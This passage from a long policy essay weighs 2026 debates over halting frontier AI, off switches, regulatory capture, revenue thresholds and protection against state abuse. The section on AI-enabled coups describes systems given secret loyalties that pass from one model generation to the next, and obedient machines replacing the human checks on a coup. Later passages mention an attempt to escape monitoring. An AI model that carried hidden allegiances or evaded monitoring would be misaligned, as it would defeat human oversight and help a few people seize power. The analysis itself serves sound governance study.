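Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A long halt could therefore lead to a great many deaths that AI would have prevented. If more advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, a ten-year halt would lead to 100 million deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so the halt would prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it lowered that risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

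| Extinction risk without a halt | Most lives a halt could save, on average | Is a ten-year halt worth 100 million lives? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41 million | No |
| 2% | 164 million | Only if it removes more than about three fifths of the risk |
| 10% | 820 million | Yes, if it removes more than about an eighth of the risk |

The figure of 10 million is an illustration, and the calculation leaves out future generations and benefits such as less poverty. Still, it shows that the benefits alone don't settle the argument. Amodei's conclusion follows if pacing makes the risk very small, and MIRI's follows if the risk stays near 10% and a halt would greatly reduce it. A halt would also give up fewer benefits than it first appears, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models and developers could still build specialised medical systems.

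### The state power a halt requires

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that a ban would give governments too much power in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that the treaties they want would stop governments themselves from building superintelligence. They say a ban need not intrude much on ordinary people today, because frontier development takes huge numbers of specialised chips. If chips and methods kept improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years, and enforcement would then be far more intrusive.

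This is fairly convincing about ordinary people, but much less so about AI researchers. Under MIRI's draft, nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Officials could interview people who used to do restricted work and track their employment, and some organisations would have to accept American and Chinese auditors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ around 5,000 researchers. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that rule violates free speech. AI methods would be harder to keep secret because researchers have already published so many.

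Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025) were less confident in an earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rated the risk of lasting authoritarian rule or something similar as medium both under a halt and in a world where governments regulate AI companies only lightly. By that estimate, a halt would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI but would not make tyranny less likely.

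### Building the ability to stop

Barnett and Scher would start with an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments could build it without agreeing to use it. They would need to know where large clusters of chips are, have the legal power to stop training on them, and be able to check that the training had stopped. Barnett and Scher argue that people who don't worry about misaligned AI should still want an off switch, because the same tools would help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous models.

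Parts of the industry have moved towards this position. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office reports in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that Hassabis said in January 2026 he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. His November outline would let the government block training, which is much of what an off switch within the United States would require. Lifland also supports the outline's mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators.

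The outline still does not provide an off switch. Officials would judge one company's model at a time, whereas an emergency might require them to stop every large training run in the country within hours. To do that, they would need a current list of data centres, a legal order ready to issue, and some practice in using it. They would also need an agreement with China, because otherwise they could stop only American companies.

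A government could misuse an off switch, for example by threatening to shut down a company it disliked. The export-control letter to Anthropic shows how quickly officials can take models off the market without publishing their reasons. Barnett and Scher would limit this danger through careful design and by having several countries enforce a halt together. A domestic law could also make a shutdown order lapse unless a court upheld it within days.

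The two camps mainly disagree about when to use the switch. Lifland would pause now, while Amodei would stop only if he came to believe that nobody could build powerful AI safely. But if the switch didn't exist by then, Anthropic could stop only its own work.

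## The objection that shared control helps large companies or the state

An off switch, a veto and even a right to inspect would each give someone new power over AI development. Some critics expect the largest developers to use that power to their own advantage, while others are more afraid of the officials who would hold it. Other critics think AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary safety measures to be enough, or that the debate distracts from harm AI already does.

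### How an industry can gain from its own regulation

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries usually seek regulation and mostly benefit from it, because a few companies share the gains while millions of people share the costs. Suppose a rule raises the price of an AI service by $5 a year for 10 million customers, and the whole $50 million goes to one developer. The developer could spend millions on lobbying and still profit, but hardly any customer would give up an afternoon to save $5. Politicians would therefore hear mostly from the developer.

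Stigler thought barriers to new competitors were among the favours industries wanted most from the state. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, had not allowed any new major airlines since 1938. Industries also want the state to hold back substitutes for their products, as butter producers wanted it to do with margarine.

David Sacks applies this theory to AI. He said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) writes in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"* that Sacks believes Anthropic is using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. On November 30, Sacks said that compliance brings "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", as VandeHei and Allen quote him, and that start-ups can't. The table shows the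 effect of an illustrative cost of $20 million a year.

| Company's annual revenue | Share of revenue that $20 million takes |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% |
| $2 billion | 1% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $50 million | 40% |

The largest company would barely notice the cost, while the smallest would probably have to find new investors or close. The largest might even welcome the rule. If the rule drove out a rival that would have taken 1% of the largest company's sales, or $200 million a year, the largest company would gain as long as more than a tenth of those sales was profit.

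Aviation also provides a reply to Sacks. In 1978 Congress passed a law ending the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, and new airlines soon appeared, even though the Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft. A state can evidently check whether a product is safe without deciding who may sell it. Kahn likewise argues that licensing doesn't have to end in capture, since plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. Aircraft manufacturing is a less reassuring example, because two companies build most of the world's large airliners. Certification is one reason few others try, though designing an airliner would be very expensive anyway.

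### Do revenue thresholds solve the problem?

Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn reports that Amodei was answering the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

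Under this rule, the company with $50 million in revenue would normally pay nothing, which removes the worst case in the table. A company just above $500 million would still pay 4% of its revenue, 40 times the largest company's share. If its profit were 10% of revenue, crossing the threshold would suddenly cost it about 40% of that profit. Lawmakers could avoid this jump by charging in proportion to revenue. At 0.1%, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000. Such a scale would suit the common industry fund for paying evaluators that Anthropic's framework mentions.

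Sacks also objects to the computing threshold of 10^25 operations because it is about 100 times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If computing were the only test, a threshold this low could cover start-ups. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, could do 10^25 operations in about 12 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $6 million, which many start-ups can afford. But under the June framework, such a start-up would stay exempt until its revenue or research spending also passed the limit.

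In October Sacks accepted that some of Anthropic's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). So on this point he and Amodei disagree mainly about where to set the threshold. Raising it to 10^27 would exempt more companies, but as methods improve, a model below that threshold could become as dangerous as today's best.

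Custom models are a harder case. Sacks says fixed costs don't work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. If testing costs $2 million per model, a company that sells 15 adapted versions pays $30 million, while a developer with one model family pays $2 million. Anthropic's framework would reduce this cost by requiring a new safety document only when a model is materially more capable than the company's earlier models in one of four risk areas, or has materially weaker safeguards. A model adapted to read hospital invoices presumably wouldn't need one. But someone would still have to decide which adaptations are harmless, and a small company may need a lawyer for that.

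Even if a threshold exempts start-ups from the law, they could still lose access to the open-weight models they build on. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks named two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that built models on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5. He was making a different point, that Americans shouldn't treat Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft. In extreme cases, the June framework would let officials require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. A developer can't do that once it has published the weights, so a large company might stop publishing them. Anthropic would lose nothing, since it had never released an open-weight model as of August, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*.

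Exempting open models would protect the start-ups that build on them, but it would also exempt releases that nobody can reverse. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise. A law could instead require tests of the largest open models before publication and place no duties on the businesses that adapt them. The tests would delay some open releases and block any model that failed, but start-ups could keep building on the rest.

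### What developers have asked for

A threshold for who must follow the rules doesn't determine who writes them. OpenAI published a proposal for governing frontier AI eight days before Anthropic published its framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI describes the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. If Congress enacted a plan like that as written, the states would lose their powers immediately and the federal duties would follow later, if at all.

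Anthropic's proposals became weaker between June and October.

| Subject | June framework | October draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress overrides them only if federal rules match or exceed the framework's strongest measures | Congress displaces three states' rules on frontier AI |
| Evaluators | Officials might license and rate them, and assign some at random | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
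| Blocking a model | Several options, including bans for listed violations | The government must prove an imminent and very large harm to a judge |

All three changes would benefit large developers, including Anthropic. This fits Stigler's theory but not Sacks's version of it, in which the law is too expensive for small companies. Here the risk is that the law is too weak to restrain big ones. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the changes. It was writing for a Congress that had passed no such law, and officials had recently taken two of its models off the market. Its November outline was stricter again. Still, anyone worried about capture has good reason to compare the drafts line by line.

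Limits on pace would restrict the leading companies and let smaller ones catch up, so they are an odd way to keep out competitors. They could still help whichever large company is in front. How much they help depends on r, which measures whether self-improvement accelerates. If r is below 1, the leader's advantage shrinks by itself, and a general slowdown would make it last longer. The advantage grows if r is above 1, and a slowdown would reduce that growth. Amodei thinks acceleration is a serious danger, and if he is right, Anthropic would be giving up some potential advantage by accepting a slowdown.

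### How AI could let a few officials rule alone

A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers to control the streets, civil servants to issue orders and workers to keep the electricity on. Any of them may refuse, stall or tell a reporter. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check by doing all these people's jobs.

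A plot that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who must help has a 1% chance of exposing it. With 1,000 helpers, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If obedient machines replace all but ten of them, the chance is about 90%. Real people don't decide independently, since fear and loyalty spread through a group, so large plots stay secret more often than this calculation suggests, but still less often than small ones.

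Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make this possible:

- **Open loyalty.** AI systems replace staff and obey one leader. In a crisis, for example, an army might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without a clear rule about which comes first.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company instructs the models that build the next generation to give it a hidden allegiance. Each generation passes this on, until an army or a ministry deploys one of them.
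- **Exclusive access.** A few people control much better AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030, the largest company could run between a million and 10 billion AI workers if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

The last estimate comes from dividing the company's expected computing power, about 10^23 operations per second, by the 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second that researchers think a brain uses. All three dangers require AI far more capable than the models of 2025. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power.

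Their analysis also counts against leaving the decisions to companies. They consider executives the most likely source of secret loyalties. Outside inspectors could look for these, which reduces the danger without letting officials direct a model. A veto is more ambiguous because an official can't use it to make a model obey, but could threaten to block a release unless the company supplied a special version.

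Even when officials veto a release in good faith, the strongest models stay with a few people in the company and the government. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share advanced capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has them to itself. A veto conflicts with that aim, but officials who block a dangerous model could reduce the conflict by giving legislators, courts and outside researchers supervised access to it.

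The government's conduct in 2026 partly supports the fear of abuse. Officials vetted the first users of GPT-5.6, withdrew two Anthropic models without publishing a legal basis, and penalised the company in the Pentagon dispute after it sought assurances against mass surveillance. None of this resembled a coup, but officials did it all without a new statute, so refusing to pass one doesn't prevent them from exerting control over AI. A narrow law might give them less freedom than they have now.

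Leaders of AI developers share some of this worry. In August, Altman complained about people so nervous about AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which Wheatley took as a reference to Amodei, but three months later Altman asked for limits himself. In his June essay, Amodei compared the danger from companies to that posed by the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state. He doubted that it was safe to entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies.

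### Safeguards against abuse by the state

| Safeguard | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several governments | Each watches the others, and none can approve or block a model alone | A government can still misuse models on its own territory |
| Published procedures | Officials apply the same tests to all equally capable models | Officials may classify the tests or ignore the procedures |
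| Courts | The agency must sue, or its emergency order lapses unless a judge upholds it | Judges may rule too late or defer to claims about national security |
| Divided authority | Congress approves the government's most important AI systems, which come from several suppliers | One party may control both Congress and the presidency |

Anthropic's June framework includes versions of the second and third safeguards. Under one of its options, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but it would also prevent them from acting on a danger that the evaluator had missed. A law can't fully protect companies from bad officials without also restricting good ones. Orders that take effect at once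 but expire within days unless a court agrees seem a better compromise.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues for divided authority. The US Senate confirms department heads but can't vote on every employee. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head, so Congress should arguably approve the systems too. But developers update models far more often than presidents replace cabinet members, so Congress would probably have to approve the rules a system follows and leave individual updates to inspectors.

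Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of selling a secretly disloyal system. The chance that all three do is about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does is about 14%. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so buying from several suppliers helps only if the loyal systems would resist.

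In June, Amodei proposed giving courts or a legal panel an off switch for fully autonomous weapons and barring the government from ever using such weapons against Americans. He would also give anyone facing a government lawsuit or penalty access to AI at least as capable as the government's. These rules would limit how the state uses AI, unlike any of the five principles in his November outline for a law. Congress could pass them alongside a veto, and passing them before officials had the veto would be safer than passing them after.

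### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments need special control over frontier development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill, as in hospitals.

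Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of highly capable systems. Operators can limit a system's permissions, monitor it and keep important decisions for people, and they have business reasons to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor put most of the defence against misuse outside the model. A model can't detect from a request for a marketing email whether the sender is a fraudster, but the recipient's email filter may detect the fraud.

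This leads them to favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over restrictions on who may build powerful models. Such restrictions would leave AI with a few developers, so one fault could affect everyone. The restrictions would also stop working once somebody got round them. Resilience includes well-defended infrastructure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

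Governments could both veto dangerous models and build resilience against them. A veto that keeps a model with strong hacking abilities off the market for six months gives hospitals that long to repair their software, but it only postpones the attack if they do nothing. The second half of Anthropic's June framework deals with resilience, and the company points out that stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. But officials have limited time and money, and a licensing dispute could easily take up most of both.

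Some evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Altman said in August that he had been wrong to expect rapid change after GPT-4 and that the economy would take longer to adapt than he first thought. Models also did poorly at inventing a new training method in Epoch AI's test, which suggests human researchers are still hard to replace.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory fits AI companies' own research less well. A developer can give its researchers a new model as soon as it is ready, without waiting for customers or an outside regulator. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that faster research isn't the same as power over the outside world, and that experiments still need chips and time. That answer is reasonable if r is low, but if r is well above 1, models could improve a great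 deal before society had adapted to the earlier ones.

The attack on Hugging Face provides evidence for both sides. Better isolation and closer reading of the logs, the ordinary precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might well have prevented it. But OpenAI failed to take them even though it had the expertise and business reasons to do so. The incident therefore supports compulsory inspection more strongly than a veto on training.

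### Putting present harms first

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think the debate is about the wrong dangers. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside current risks. She pointed out in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The report says companies are also less comfortable with the subjects of mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres.

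These critics have some grounds for complaint about the proposals. Anthropic's October draft would let officials block a model only to prevent harm on a very large scale. The false homicide tip to Philadelphia police and the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal both did far less harm than that. A veto on training would not help someone arrested on a false tip or change how an army chooses its targets.

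Present and future harms are not always separate, though. The Associated Press also lists uncontrolled hacking among the subjects companies would rather avoid, yet Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. An inspector who reads a company's logs could notice a false police tip as well as an attempt to escape monitoring. Incident reporting could also cover both kinds of harm if lawmakers lowered the threshold for reporting. Anthropic's framework repeats California's narrow definition of an incident, so it would probably leave out most of the incidents companies disclosed in 2026.

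It is hard to measure whether attention to future risks displaces work on present ones. Congress passes few technology laws, so legislators who spend a session on frontier models may well postpone work on surveillance, though they could address both in one bill.

### Do the companies' motives matter?

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press in September that the companies' warnings seemed meant to win over investors before the companies sold shares to the public, and to prepare for the midterm elections. He said the largest companies were building a moat around the industry by presenting themselves as the safest investment, and were "using the safety as the reason" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled*, 2026). Other specialists interviewed for the story thought the companies wanted public favour and a chance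 to set their own safety rules. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But Anthropic was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also asked why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down. Antitrust law and competition partly explain this, but neither prevents a company from slowing down alone for a while, as OpenAI had already done in August.

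Requests for regulation are weak evidence of a company's motives, because sincere and cynical companies both have reasons to make them. Suppose 90% of sincere companies and 60% of cynical ones would ask for rules. Someone who thought a company had a 50% chance of being sincere should raise that only to 60% after hearing the request (0.9 ÷ 1.5). Actions against a company's own interests would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic's six-week delay set its progress back by only a few days, according to the AI Futures Project's model, and its shares rose. The critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups tend to profit from lighter rules.

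Readers can judge most of the proposals without settling any of this. A 60-day waiting period has the same effect on research no matter who suggests it, and anyone can check whether a draft bill exempts small companies. Motives matter where outsiders have to take a company's word, for example about the redacted evidence in METR's assessment or Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Distrust of Anthropic is a strong reason not to rely on its promises, and a fairly good reason to give someone else the legal power to enforce them.
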